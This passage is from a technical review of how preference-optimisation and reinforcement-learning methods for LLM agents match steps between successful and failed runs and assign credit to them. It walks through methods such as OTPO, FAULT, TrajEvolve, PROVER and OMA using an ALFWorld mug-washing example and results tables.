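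In the offline tests, the learner trained on a fixed set of recorded movements by simulated robots. In the online tests, it had to explore Meta-World tasks itself. The offline figures are average scores over nine datasets with two learning algorithms, IQL and ReBRAC, and the online figures are average success rates over nine tasks:

| Reward | Offline, IQL | Offline, ReBRAC | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
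| Transport | 73.5 | 83.6 | 43.5% |
| TemporalOT | 77.3 | 84.3 | 50.0% |
| Nearest step | 75.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Segment rule | 78.7 | 84.3 | 48.8% |

Offline, the nearest-step rule did at least as well as plain transport, and all four rules performed nearly equally with ReBRAC, which the researchers tuned separately for each reward. Online, the nearest-step rule failed on every task. A robot can score well under it by staying near the start, because the expert's run also includes the starting position. The segment rule came close to TemporalOT once Dong and colleagues smoothed its rewards over time. Even without smoothing, it averaged 45.9% and beat plain transport on every task.

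Dong and colleagues also increased the number of expert runs from 1 to 20 in the offline setting. Performance declined under optimal transport and the nearest-step rule, but not under the two rules that use time. With more expert runs, a step is more likely to resemble some expert step from the wrong stage of the task.

These results are consistent with the finding that TemporalOT does badly on sped-up videos. The segment rule and TemporalOT both assume that the learner and the expert move at a similar speed, which was roughly true in these tests but isn't true of a 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure in ALFWorld. Training on recorded preference pairs resembles the offline setting, where the simplest rule was often sufficient, but distances between robot positions are much more meaningful than distances between an agent's commands.

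### OTPO: weighting tokens by transport

A trainer with a preference pair can put the transport plan directly into the DPO loss, so that each pair of steps counts in proportion to the weight they share:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} \big(\ell_i^+ - \ell_j^-\big) \Big)$$

The sum splits into a separate part for each run, with each preferred log-ratio weighted by its row total and each rejected one by its column total. In ordinary transport, these totals are always $1/N$ and $1/M$, so the loss is identical to the length-averaged loss described earlier, and the matching has no effect whatever the cost function. If each pair has its own comparison, the matching does affect training, but only after the first update, as with padding.

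Unbalanced transport avoids this because its marginals depend on the match. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang et al., 2025) uses it in OTPO, a method for single replies. The cost of matching two tokens is the distance between their hidden states, the vectors that represent them in the model's last layer. Each token starts with a weight of 1, as in ordinary DPO, and tokens without a close counterpart in the other reply lose weight. OTPO then rescales the weights so that each reply's total equals the length of the shorter reply.

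The method gives more weight to what the two answers have in common, because Li and colleagues reason that the parts most relevant to a question tend to appear in both. For example, two answers about France's capital will both mention Paris, while one adds a remark about museums and the other a list of writers.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied prompts, with a reward model choosing the best and worst of five sampled replies to each. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2, including tests that replace one part of the method:

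| Token weights | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 48.14% | 51.52% | 2,168 |
| Equal totals, uniform weights | 52.60% | 46.36% | 1,796 |
| Equal totals, simple similarity | 53.28% | 46.09% | 1,757 |
| Equal totals, transport (OTPO) | 53.37% | 47.58% | 1,791 |
| Transport, each reply's original total | 48.51% | 52.12% | 2,167 |

OTPO improved the length-controlled win rate by 5.2 points over DPO, a relative gain of 10.9%. About 4.5 points came from making the two sides' total weights equal, without any matching. Transport added another 0.8 points, but only 0.4 when each reply kept its original total weight. The simple similarity rule, which compares each token with the average of the other reply, did almost as well. OTPO's plain win rate was lower than DPO's, partly because its answers were shorter and automated judges tend to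 favour long ones.

OTPO's gains over DPO were smaller in three other combinations of model and dataset, at 0.5 to 1.7 points. In a summarisation test with a 3-billion-parameter model, OTPO beat the best alternative by 8.6 points, but the test counted overlong summaries as losses, which favours a method that produces concise ones. Two people compared OTPO's and DPO's answers to 50 questions with those of the untrained model. They preferred OTPO's answers 62% and 64% of the time and DPO's 46% and 50%, but their judgements correlated only weakly.

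### From tokens to agent steps

Much of OTPO's improvement doesn't depend on optimal transport. Giving two runs equal total weight requires no matching, and someone training agents could test it by changing one line of the loss.

The assumption behind the token weights is less likely to hold. In an agent's runs, the actions that both sides share are often routine. The table applies OTPO's weighting to the mug example, with a cost of 0 for identical actions and 1 for different ones, and without the entropic term:

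| Step | Weight with $\lambda = 1$ | Weight with $\lambda = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each shared action, in both runs | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| wash mug | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Each "look around" | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Washing, the step that made the difference, gets less credit than walking to the shelf, and its weight shrinks further as $\lambda$ decreases. The weights on the rejected side happen to be more sensible, because the harmless "look around" steps get little blame and placing the dirty mug gets a lot. But if the mug had been clean, the looking around would have decided the preference and still had little effect on training.

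Hidden states could improve on this because they reflect both a token and the text before it. The two "place mug" steps would then be some distance apart, though how far would depend on whether the model's representation captures the washing. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) includes context more explicitly when comparing failed runs with a successful one, by encoding each step's observation together with its action so that the same command in two situations remains distinguishable.

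Other token-weighting methods don't assume that shared content is important. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* prompts the model to judge which of two replies is better and gives more weight to the tokens the model attends to when answering. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on rejected tokens when penalising them would interfere with preferred behaviour, and never raises the penalty above DPO's. Applied to agents, such a rule might reduce the penalty on "go to shelf" in the rejected run, whereas OTPO's weighting would increase it.

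Errors in the weights may also matter more for agents than for single replies. A few badly weighted tokens make little difference in a reply with hundreds of them, but one badly weighted step in a five-step run can change most of the signal.

### Transport between whole segments

Transport can also match whole runs or excerpts instead of the steps inside them. *Which Successes Make Good References?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to assign successful reference runs to failed ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to get more preference labels from very little human feedback.

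Their method, VOTP, starts with about ten labelled pairs of short robot videos and thousands of unlabelled pairs. A pretrained video model turns each clip into a single list of numbers, and transport matches the labelled clips with the unlabelled ones. Suppose people preferred clip A to clip B, and the method has to rank the unlabelled clips C and D. If A shares a weight of 0.4 with C and 0.1 with D, and B shares 0.1 with C and 0.4 with D, the score in favour of C is

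$$0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15$$

The first product measures how well the new pair matches the labelled pair in the same order, and the second measures how well it matches in reverse order. When there are several labelled pairs, VOTP adds up their scores and keeps only labels whose combined score is far enough from zero. It then trains a reward model on the original and new labels.

With ten labelled pairs, this raised the average score on four simulated walking and hopping datasets from 65.3 to 92.8, about the same as training with correct labels for all the additional pairs (92.4). On four Meta-World tasks, average success rose from 31.0% to 67.6%, compared with 80.1% with correct labels. A real robot arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts instead of five, and opened a drawer in seven instead of five.

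Transport also did better here than simpler similarity rules, such as copying the label of the most similar labelled pair. This is a stronger result for transport than the small gain in OTPO's token weights, but it concerns a different task. Luu and colleagues use transport to predict which of two clips is better, and their matching doesn't identify which moment in a clip made it better. A similar method could help a developer who has many unlabelled agent runs and few labels, but the developer would still have to decide how each new label should affect the individual steps.

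## The credit given to matched and unmatched steps

Step credit is how much more or less likely training should make each step. Assigning it is a separate decision from choosing which steps correspond, but many methods merge the two. For example, a loss that compares only matched pairs gives unmatched steps zero credit, while whole-run DPO gives every step equal credit and needs no matching. Two trainers could therefore match the mug runs in the same way but teach the agent different things.

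### Options for an unmatched step

Suppose a low gap cost has left "wash mug" and both "look around" steps unmatched. The trainer can drop these steps from the loss, compare each with a placeholder, reward or penalise each one alone, or spread their credit over other steps. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a separate comparison for each matched pair, the coefficients at the start of training are:

| Treatment | wash mug | Each "look around" | Each shared action, preferred / rejected |
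|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0 | 0 | +0.05 / −0.05 |
| Compare with a placeholder | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 / −0.05 |
| Reward or penalise alone | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 / −0.05 |
| Spread evenly over shared actions | 0 | 0 | +0.0625 / −0.075 |

Dropping a step is the cautious choice because the agent is neither rewarded nor penalized for it. *SWE-MeM* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for coding agents that manage their own memory, drops suspect steps in successful runs, such as invalid tool calls and repetitive content. In the mug example, dropping would also remove the washing, so it suits suspect steps better than steps that may explain the label.

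A placeholder gives the real actions the same initial coefficients as rewarding or penalising them alone, but it also changes the probability of writing "no action". (TIPO's gate would cancel the penalty on the two looks as well.) Masking the placeholder's log-ratio avoids this side effect and amounts to rewarding or penalising the real step alone. This involves only one history, so there is no residual partition term. But it assumes that the best policy would take a rewarded action more often, or a penalised action less often, than the reference model does in that situation. The assumption holds for washing a dirty mug but is doubtful for the first look.

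Some methods therefore judge each step instead of relying on the label. In *StraTA* (2026), the agent reviews its own run and flags actions that neither helped it succeed nor followed its plan, and the method adjusts the reward for those actions alone. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) scores each step by a model's estimate of the probability that it made progress. In one ALFWorld task, all eight runs failed, but opening the fridge and taking the potato still scored high, while attempts that did nothing scored near zero. This kind of model can score "wash mug" without a matching step in the other trajectory. But it might also reward carrying the dirty mug to the shelf, because steps that went somewhere new tended to score well.

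Spreading credit evenly works badly here because the rejected run has more surplus credit to spread, so the two opening steps no longer cancel. Training then makes "go to table" slightly less likely, even though both agents needed it. Redistribution methods normally divide credit according to each part's estimated contribution. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists RED, which redistributes reward over tokens, and SPA-RL, which estimates progress with a small neural network.

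An unmatched preferred step can also indicate an omission in the rejected run. The trainer then has to decide which step to blame for the omission. *DRACO* (2026) uses a language model to read the run and name the steps responsible for each criterion the agent passed or failed. If the agent never did something, the model's instructions allow it to blame the last step by which the agent should have done it. In the mug example, that step is "place mug", because the mug had to be washed first. The two looks would not be blamed, and matching alone would not have identified "place mug".

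### Does similarity hide the reason for the preference?

The main objection to matching by similarity is an argument with three premises:

1. Matching by similarity pairs the steps on which two runs agree.
2. The reason for the preference usually lies in the steps on which they differ.
3. Training gives credit mainly to the matched pairs.

If all three hold, training concentrates on the steps that matter least.

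Whether matched steps agree depends on what the similarity score measures. The longest common subsequence pairs only identical actions, so its matched steps always agree. Edit distance also pairs different actions, such as "wash mug" and "look around", but only because they are left over between the shared actions. A score that compared the agents' situations could pair steps where the situations are similar but the actions differ. These pairs are the informative ones because they show what each agent did when facing much the same choice.

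A trainer could look for such pairs directly. With Truong and colleagues' measure of memory overlap, $J$, a simple score is

$$I(i,j) = J(m_i^+, m_j^-)\;\mathbf{1}[a_i^+ \neq a_j^-]$$

Every pair of identical actions scores 0. "Wash mug" and the first "look around" score 1.00 because both agents had the same memory, and no other pair scores above 0.75. The rule therefore finds the only pair in the example that meets the same-history condition. Truong and colleagues' own similarity ranks that pair below the two "place mug" steps. Their focal weighting doesn't correct this, because it emphasises pairs the model ranks poorly, and these may not be the pairs that decided the outcome.

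This reply to the objection does not cover situations that arise in only one run. The most damaging decision in the rejected run was to put down a dirty mug. The preferred agent was never at the shelf with a dirty mug, so no score can match that decision to a comparable one in the preferred run.

The reason for a preference must lie in some difference between the runs or their circumstances, but that difference need not be in the actions. Both agents placed a mug, and one placement failed only because of the mug's condition. Many differences, such as the first look, are also irrelevant to the label. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, had a strong model list the errors in 2,880 ALFWorld runs, and it found an average of 3.4 even in successful runs, compared with 5.1 in failed ones. A rule that rewarded everything unique to the preferred run would reward many of the errors in successful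 runs.

The premise about credit is the easiest for a trainer to change. It holds when the loss uses only matched pairs, but not when whole-run DPO is added, as in Truong and colleagues' method. Even pairs whose steps agree can be useful, such as the two "place mug" steps when the model distinguishes their histories.

The objection is therefore strong against a rule that compares only the text of actions and drops unmatched steps. It is much weaker against a rule that compares situations or gives unmatched steps their own credit.

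### Weighting steps by how they differ

If the differences are informative, a trainer might naturally give them more weight. FIGA and TPO, two older methods for single replies, show that much depends on how the trainer obtains and measures the differences.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, introduced FIGA, which starts with a poor reply from a 7-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT revises the reply with as few changes as possible, guided by a good reference answer. Edit distance then shows which tokens ChatGPT added, deleted or substituted. If $\tilde{y}$ is the revised reply and $\hat{y}$ the original, the loss is

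$$L = -\sum_t \tilde{w}_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_t \mid \tilde{y}_{<t}, u) + \sum_t \hat{w}_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, u)$$

The weight $\tilde{w}_t$ has one value for added and substituted tokens and another, possibly zero, for unchanged tokens. The weight $\hat{w}_t$ is positive for deleted and substituted tokens and zero for the rest. Training therefore encourages the corrections and discourages the text they replaced, while the shared text has little effect. Guo and colleagues report gains of 3.2 points over the model before this training and 1.8 points over PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

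If unchanged steps have zero weight, this rule would reward "wash mug" in the mug runs, penalise both looks and ignore the other steps. This is nearly the opposite of OTPO, whose weights favour what the two sides share. The rule would teach the agent to wash the mug but would not penalise placing a dirty one. If the mug had been clean, the rule would be right to penalise the looks but wrong to reward washing.

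In FIGA, ChatGPT edited each reply to improve it, so the differences between the two versions are likely to be corrections, whereas two independently recorded agent runs also differ by accident. FIGA's loss also needs care because it keeps lowering the probability of a discouraged token at full strength, without the shrinking gradient weight of DPO.

Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, apply weights to the steps of mathematical solutions. Their method, tree preference optimisation, learns from a ranked list of ten solutions to each problem instead of a single pair. For simplicity, it assumes that any two solutions have the same number of steps, $K$, and compares them position by position. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two steps at position $k$, the intended margin appears to be

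$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1 + s_k)\,\beta\left(\ell_k^+ - \ell_k^-\right)$$

(The printed formula applies the weight only to the preferred step. But then two identical steps with the same history would not have the zero margin that Liao and colleagues say they have.)

The weights are meant to help the model focus on the steps that distinguish two solutions, but the formula gives identical steps a weight of 2 and unrelated steps a weight of 1. In the mug example, if different actions count as unrelated, only the two opening positions get the higher weight, and they cancel anyway. If the trainer lined up the endings first, "go to shelf" and "place mug" would count twice as much as the comparison between washing and looking around. A weight of $1 - s_k$ would give more weight to steps that differ, but it would also remove the useful contrast between placing a clean mug and placing a dirty one, unless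 the embeddings included the mug's condition.

The motivation for the similarity weights is still sound. In one example, two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem are worded differently, while a third is worded much like the first but multiplies in the wrong order. DPO ranked this wrong solution above the second. Training with the similarity weights narrowed the margin between the two correct solutions, as Liao and colleagues intended. This may be because a larger weight makes the loss level off sooner, after which training stops pushing similar steps apart.

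The weights made little difference to accuracy. Removing them lowered the average on four mathematics tests from 54.43% to 54.00% with one 7-billion-parameter model, and from 73.36% to 73.11% with another. Learning from single pairs instead of ranked lists lowered the average more, by 2.44 and 1.20 points. Liao and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with and without the weights and found a statistically significant difference on every test, so the small effect is probably real.

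When weights are unequal, the values of intermediate histories also no longer cancel. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* addresses this by changing the training objective so that the penalty for drifting from the reference model at each token is proportional to that token's weight. The resulting policy is only near-optimal, since the exact solution is intractable.

### Where the penalty lands

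A better test of a credit rule is whether it penalizes the step that caused the failure. Zhu and colleagues checked this for FAULT, a reinforcement-learning method in which the agent diagnoses its own completed runs. Each diagnosis names a type of error, the step where it occurred and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any error whose quotation doesn't appear there. The method then compares successful and failed runs of the same task to estimate how strongly each type of error is associated with failure. It uses these estimates to set the penalty for each type, although an association doesn't show that the error caused the failure.

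The prices determine a run's total penalty $P$ and how the method divides it:

$$\delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

Here $h_t$ is the total severity of the errors found at step $t$, multiplied by 1.5 for the earliest step with an error of positive severity. Suppose a diagnosis of the rejected mug run lists the second look as a wasted step, with severity 0.2, and "place mug" as skipping a requirement, with severity 1. The look then gets 23% of the penalty and "place mug" 77%. A cap on $P$ keeps the penalty smaller than the reward for success, so a successful run with many errors still scores above a failed one.

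As a check on where the penalties fell, a separate language model that couldn't see them read 300 failed ALFWorld runs and marked the earliest step in each whose correction would most likely have led to success. FAULT gave its largest penalty to that step in 82 runs, and GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same environment state, did so in 21. Every run had 30 steps, so a random choice would have been right in about 10 runs. GiGPO's largest penalty came a median of five steps after the step the model marked.

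Methods that score each step alone are known to blame later steps for an earlier mistake, because those steps inherit the mistake and look worse. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination. Their method uses a model's attention patterns to estimate which steps depend on which, then shifts the evidence of error back towards its likely source.

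The judge in the FAULT test is a language model, and nobody checked its labels by changing the chosen step and continuing the run. When it labelled 48 runs a second time, the two labels were within one step of each other in only 75% of cases. The 300 GiGPO runs also came from a separate training run, so the two methods were not assigning blame for the same failures. FAULT's penalties, like the judge's labels, come from a language model reading the transcript, so the two may share errors that GiGPO, which doesn't use a model in this way, would not.

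A mechanical check without a judge supports the same conclusion. FAULT gave validly written actions that had no effect 3.67 times an even share of the penalty, while GiGPO gave them 0.57 times an even share. This is evidence that FAULT finds wasted steps, but a wasted step doesn't necessarily cause a failure, as the first look in the mug example shows.

The improved placement came with better performance on long tasks. From the same starting model, FAULT succeeded on 91.0% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and GiGPO on 80.6%. On question answering with at most four steps, FAULT scored 43.8% and GiGPO 46.5%, possibly because the final reward in such short runs already comes soon after the mistake. An earlier version of FAULT that applied the diagnostic penalty to every step of a run reached 77.6% on ALFWorld, but it also differed in other ways, so locating errors may not explain the whole gap.

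### Removing steps and replaying the run

A trainer with a simulator can test a step's importance without having a model judge it. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a successful run, removes one step and any later actions that become impossible without it, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the removed steps were redundant.

Replaying the preferred mug run without "wash mug" shows whether washing was necessary, which the preference label does not show. The agent can still go to the shelf and place the mug, but the task fails, so the method labels washing as necessary. If the mug had already been clean, the replay would have succeeded and washing would have been redundant.

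The test can't determine whether the two looks were necessary, because it needs a successful run and the rejected agent failed. Even if the mug had been clean and both runs had succeeded, the method would have kept the looks, because it labels all information-gathering steps as necessary by default. A replay follows recorded actions, so removing an observation can't change what the agent does next, even if the agent originally relied on it.

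A failed replay doesn't prove that a step was necessary either. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. The detour was pointless, but removing only the return trip leaves the agent in the bathroom, so the task fails.

For failed runs, the method uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the replay labels. On ALFWorld, this model's output matched the replay labels for 95.1% of steps in successful runs. In failed runs, where no replay label exists, it matched another language model's output 85.0% of the time. The agent gets extra credit for the steps before the first one that is invalid or that the model labels redundant. In the rejected mug run, "go to table" and "take mug" would still get this credit even if the model wrongly labelled the first look redundant.

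With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, TrajEvolve succeeded on 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO. Much of this improvement came from also training on repaired versions of old runs, for instance with redundant steps removed. Leaving out these repaired runs hurt performance more than leaving out the step credit. The same procedure could improve preference pairs, because a successful run and a shortened copy that still succeeds differ only in steps the agent didn't need, much as FIGA's two replies differ mainly in corrections.

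*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates choosing a step from deciding how much credit it gets. In its method, PROVER, a language model compares a successful run with failed runs of the same task and picks a short segment that may explain the difference. The agent then continues the task eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it. If the agent succeeds more often when it starts after the segment, the segment earns the difference in success rate as extra credit. For example, if the agent succeeded in three of eight attempts starting before it washed the mug and seven of eight starting after, the washing step would earn 0.5.

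In a search task, between 58.5% and 72.4% of the segments chosen by four models passed this test, compared with 19.5% of random segments. Passing doesn't prove that a segment helped, because a segment that changes nothing will still pass about 40% of the time if the agent has even odds of success before and after it.

PROVER's results also depended on how the segments were chosen. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, it averaged 64.4% across ALFWorld, WebShop and the search task when a model chose them. Random segments with the same verification averaged 59.7%, slightly below the 60.1% of ordinary GRPO, which gives every step of a run the same credit.

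## Measured effects of length and of the matching rule

Researchers can tell whether one of these choices matters only by changing it and keeping the rest fixed. Few such experiments use preference pairs. Most of the useful measurements come from reinforcement learning and from distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's assessment of the student's actions.

### How long runs gain influence

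Many trainers split an agent's run into one example per turn to keep the model's input short. GRPO then gives every turn the run's advantage, which is the run's reward relative to the group average. Zhang and colleagues developed Outcome-Mass Alignment (OMA) because this can give longer runs extra influence. If the software computes the group average over turns, a 50-turn run counts 50 times. If it also averages the loss over tokens, a run's share of the training weight grows with the amount of text the agent wrote.

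In the ALFWorld pair described earlier, with a success in 14 turns and a failure after 50, the failure supplies 78.1% of the results in the average and 79.5% of the training weight.

The shift in the average follows from a short calculation. Let run $i$ have $n_i$ turns and reward $y_i$, and let $E$ be the average over runs. Since $E[ny] = E[n]\,E[y] + \text{Cov}(n,y)$, the average over turns is

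$$\mu_{\text{turns}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i y_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \frac{E[ny]}{E[n]} = \mu_{\text{runs}} + \frac{\text{Cov}(n,y)}{E[n]}$$

The average reward changes only if length and reward are correlated. In the ALFWorld pair, the mean length is 32 and the covariance is −9, so the average falls by 0.28, from 0.50 to 0.22. If failures were shorter than successes, the average would rise. The same algebra applies to the loss. If run $i$ has $D_i$ tokens and an average loss of $L_i$ per token, weighting runs by their token counts instead of equally changes the total loss by $\text{Cov}(D,L)/E[D]$.

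OMA counts each run's reward once in the average and gives each run the same total weight in the loss. The table applies these two corrections to the ALFWorld pair, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The last column shows whether training, on balance, raises or lowers the probability of the recorded actions.

| Correction | Advantage, success / failure | Weight, success / failure | Weighted average |
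|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.78 / −0.22 | 20.5% / 79.5% | −0.01 |
| Average only | +0.50 / −0.50 | 20.5% / 79.5% | −0.29 |
| Weights only | +0.78 / −0.22 | 50% / 50% | +0.28 |
| Both | +0.50 / −0.50 | 50% / 50% | 0 |

Without any correction, the two distortions nearly cancel, because the success has a small weight but a large advantage. Correcting only the average stops them from cancelling, so training mostly discourages whatever the agent did. The training losses that Zhang and colleagues logged show the same pattern. There was a downward push with only the average corrected, an upward push with only the weights corrected, and almost no push with both corrected.

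### Gains in ALFWorld, mixed results in WebShop

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks each version completed after 150 updates. The last column averages two later runs with new seeds.

| Correction | 1.5B | 3B | 3B, later runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 74.2 | 70.3 |
| Average only | 38.3 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| Weights only | 76.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
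| Both (OMA) | 82.8 | 81.2 | 86.3 |

Each score comes from 128 tasks, so the original gains from OMA amount to 12 tasks with the smaller model and 9 with the larger one. A single score near 75% has a sampling error of almost 4 points, so neither gain would be convincing alone. The later runs are much stronger evidence, because the worst OMA run across all three seeds of the 3B model (81.2%) beat the best uncorrected run (74.2%).

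The harm from correcting only the average is less certain. In one of the two later runs, the version with only that correction ended with the same result as uncorrected GRPO. The collapse to 38.3% comes from a single run. Zhang and colleagues excluded from the results their further ALFWorld runs with the 1.5B model and all runs of a 7B model.

WebShop failures are about as long as successes, or shorter, so the covariance formula predicts small or inconsistent effects there. With the 1.5B model, OMA raised success from 65.6% to 70.3%, but with the 3B model it lowered success from 64.8% to 57.0%. In two later runs of the 1.5B model, success was 58.2% with OMA and 47.3% without it. The score without OMA was thus 18 points lower than in the original run, although the later tests also sampled the model's answers slightly differently. With variation that large, the single-run WebShop comparisons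 are weak evidence. Averaged over all of training, the 1.5B model's success rate was about a point lower with OMA in the later runs and practically unchanged in the original run.

OMA also raised success from 64.8% to 73.4% in a modified WebShop, where a wrong purchase no longer ended the run and exact success earned a much larger reward. This fits the idea that OMA helps when failed runs are long, but the modification changed the reward as well as the length.

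Zhang and colleagues also used recorded batches to compute how each version would update the model. In six ALFWorld batches, the fully corrected update pointed in nearly the same direction as the uncorrected one, with a cosine similarity between 0.93 and 1.00, but it was usually larger, by up to 70%. Small differences in direction could add up over 150 updates, but the gain could also come partly from the larger updates.

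For preference pairs, the closest parallel is the choice between summing and averaging over tokens. At the start of training, whole-run DPO weights all tokens equally. The failure in the ALFWorld pair has 3.9 times as many tokens as the success, so it gets more total weight, as in the version that did worst. Dividing by length balances the two sides, as OMA does. The parallel is imperfect because DPO's gradient shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly, while GRPO keeps sampling new failures. The GRPO result is a good reason to test averaging on preference data with very long failures, but it doesn't show that averaging would help there.

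Giving runs equal weight is also a choice. Zhang and colleagues contrast OMA with AsyncWebRL, which gives longer runs more weight to penalize long failures more strongly and teach agents to finish sooner.

### Choosing a successful run for each failed one

Li and colleagues test matching rules more directly, though on whole runs. In their form of distillation, the student attempts a task, the teacher assigns probabilities to the student's actions, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher also receives a successful run of the same task as a reference, which may help it identify the student's mistakes. A task can have several successful runs, so the trainer needs a rule for choosing one.

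They describe the choice as optimal transport from failed runs to successful ones. Each of the $N$ failed runs has a weight of $1/N$, but the successful runs have no required totals. Without those totals, the choice for one failed run puts no limit on the choice for another, so the problem splits into $N$ separate ones:

$$\min_{\Gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} c(i,j)\,\Gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j c(i,j) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_j \Gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}$$

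Suppose two failed runs have matching costs of 0.2 and 0.3 with success A, and 0.5 and 0.9 with success B. Ordinary transport with equal totals has to use both successes, and its best plan has an average cost of 0.40. Without fixed totals, both failures go to A at an average cost of 0.25. The method therefore matches each failure to its nearest success, so the matches depend entirely on how it measures distance.

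Li and colleagues measure similarity by dividing the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two action lists by the length of one of the lists. In the mug example, the rejected run shares four of the preferred run's five actions, so the score is 0.8. Another successful agent might also look around twice, then open and close a cupboard, wash the mug and put it on the shelf. That nine-step run would contain all six actions of the rejected run in order, so it would score 1.0 and become the reference. Edit distance would choose the five-step run, because it is two edits away from the rejected run and the nine-step run is three edits away.

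The divisor used to normalise the LCS score can change which reference is chosen for a failed run. On ALFWorld, Li and colleagues divide the number of shared actions by the length of the shorter run, which is usually the reference because failing agents often continue to the 30-step limit. A six-step reference with five shared actions (0.83) then scores higher than a ten-step reference with seven (0.70). Edit distance would tend to choose the ten-step reference, because the distance to a long failed run is close to that run's length minus the number of shared actions. For a 30-step failed run, this is 23 for the ten-step reference and 25 for the six-step one. On customer-service tasks, they divide by the length of the failed run instead. That length is the same for every candidate reference, so the ranking depends only on the number of shared actions, which favours long references. Some of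 the difference between LCS and edit distance may therefore come from how length is treated.

### When shared actions imply a shared state

If two runs start in the same latent state and the environment is deterministic, identical opening actions keep them in the same state. The longest common prefix uses only this guarantee, so it ignores everything after the first difference. That is too strict if the difference was a harmless detour. A common subsequence can also match steps after the detour.

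Li and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for LCS. Before each matched pair of actions, each run has a stretch of unmatched actions, which may be empty. They assume that these two stretches are recoverable, meaning that both lead to the same state whenever both start in the same state. Under this assumption, every matched action took place in the same latent state in both runs.

The proof goes through the matches in order. The runs start in the same state, and the opening stretches bring them to a common state before the first match. Both runs then take the same matched action, so they remain in the same state. The next two stretches bring them to a common state again, and so on to the last match.

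In the mug example, the unmatched stretches between "take mug" and "go to shelf" are "wash mug" in one run and two "look around" steps in the other. If the mug starts dirty, only the first stretch leaves it clean, so the assumption fails and the remaining matches join different states. If the mug starts clean, both stretches leave it clean and the theorem applies. The LCS score is 0.8 in both cases, so it can't show whether the assumption holds.

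The assumption that every stretch is recoverable often can't hold for failed runs. If it held and the last actions of the two runs matched, both runs would end in the same state. When success depends only on that final state, they would then both succeed or both fail. So a failed run that ends with the same action as its successful reference must contain at least one unrecoverable stretch, and every match after that stretch is suspect.

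A further result estimates when a reference improves the teacher's assessments. Suppose all $m$ matches join equal states, the reference improves the assessment of each matched step by at least $g$ on average, and it worsens the others by at most $b$ on average. For a failed run of $T$ steps, the average benefit is then at least

$$(g+b)\,\frac{m}{T} - b$$

This is positive when $m/T$ exceeds $b/(g+b)$. If good and bad effects are equally large, more than half of the failed run's steps must match. A ten-step reference can match at most a third of the steps in a 30-step failed run, so $b$ would have to be less than half of $g$. Li and colleagues don't measure $b$ or $g$, so the bound can be used to explain how references could help, but not to predict that they will.

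### What the choice of reference changed

The table compares eight rules with ordinary distillation, in which the teacher sees no reference. ALFWorld scores are success rates in rooms the student had not seen in training. The airline tasks come from τ³-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and their scores are average success rates per attempt. BM25 measures overlap in wording, and the embedding rule measures similarity in meaning.

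| Reference | ALFWorld, 3B | ALFWorld, 7B | Airline, 2B | Airline, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 83.6 | 64.6 | 51.2 |
| Random success | 70.9 | 83.6 | 64.6 | 35.0 |
| Shortest success | 71.6 | 87.3 | 59.2 | 43.3 |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 89.6 | 69.6 | 23.3 |
| Embedding | 72.4 | 90.3 | 65.0 | 30.4 |
| Token overlap | 76.1 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 28.7 |
| Edit distance | 70.1 | 88.8 | 60.8 | 27.1 |
| Common prefix | 74.6 | 84.3 | 54.2 | 27.1 |
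| LCS | 85.8 | 94.0 | 68.8 | 65.4 |

LCS scores highest in three columns and close to the highest in the fourth. The row without a reference is not a fair control because its method used all of the student's runs for training, while the others used only failed ones. When Li and colleagues restricted ordinary distillation to failed runs, it scored 71.6 and 78.4 on ALFWorld and 62.9 and 54.6 on the airline tasks.

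Measured against this control, LCS has larger gains on ALFWorld, at 14.2 and 15.7 points. The control also changes the conclusion about the other rules, which clearly hurt performance only with the 4B airline student. With the 7B student, every rule beat the control, even random choice. With the 3B student, most rules were level with the control or somewhat better.

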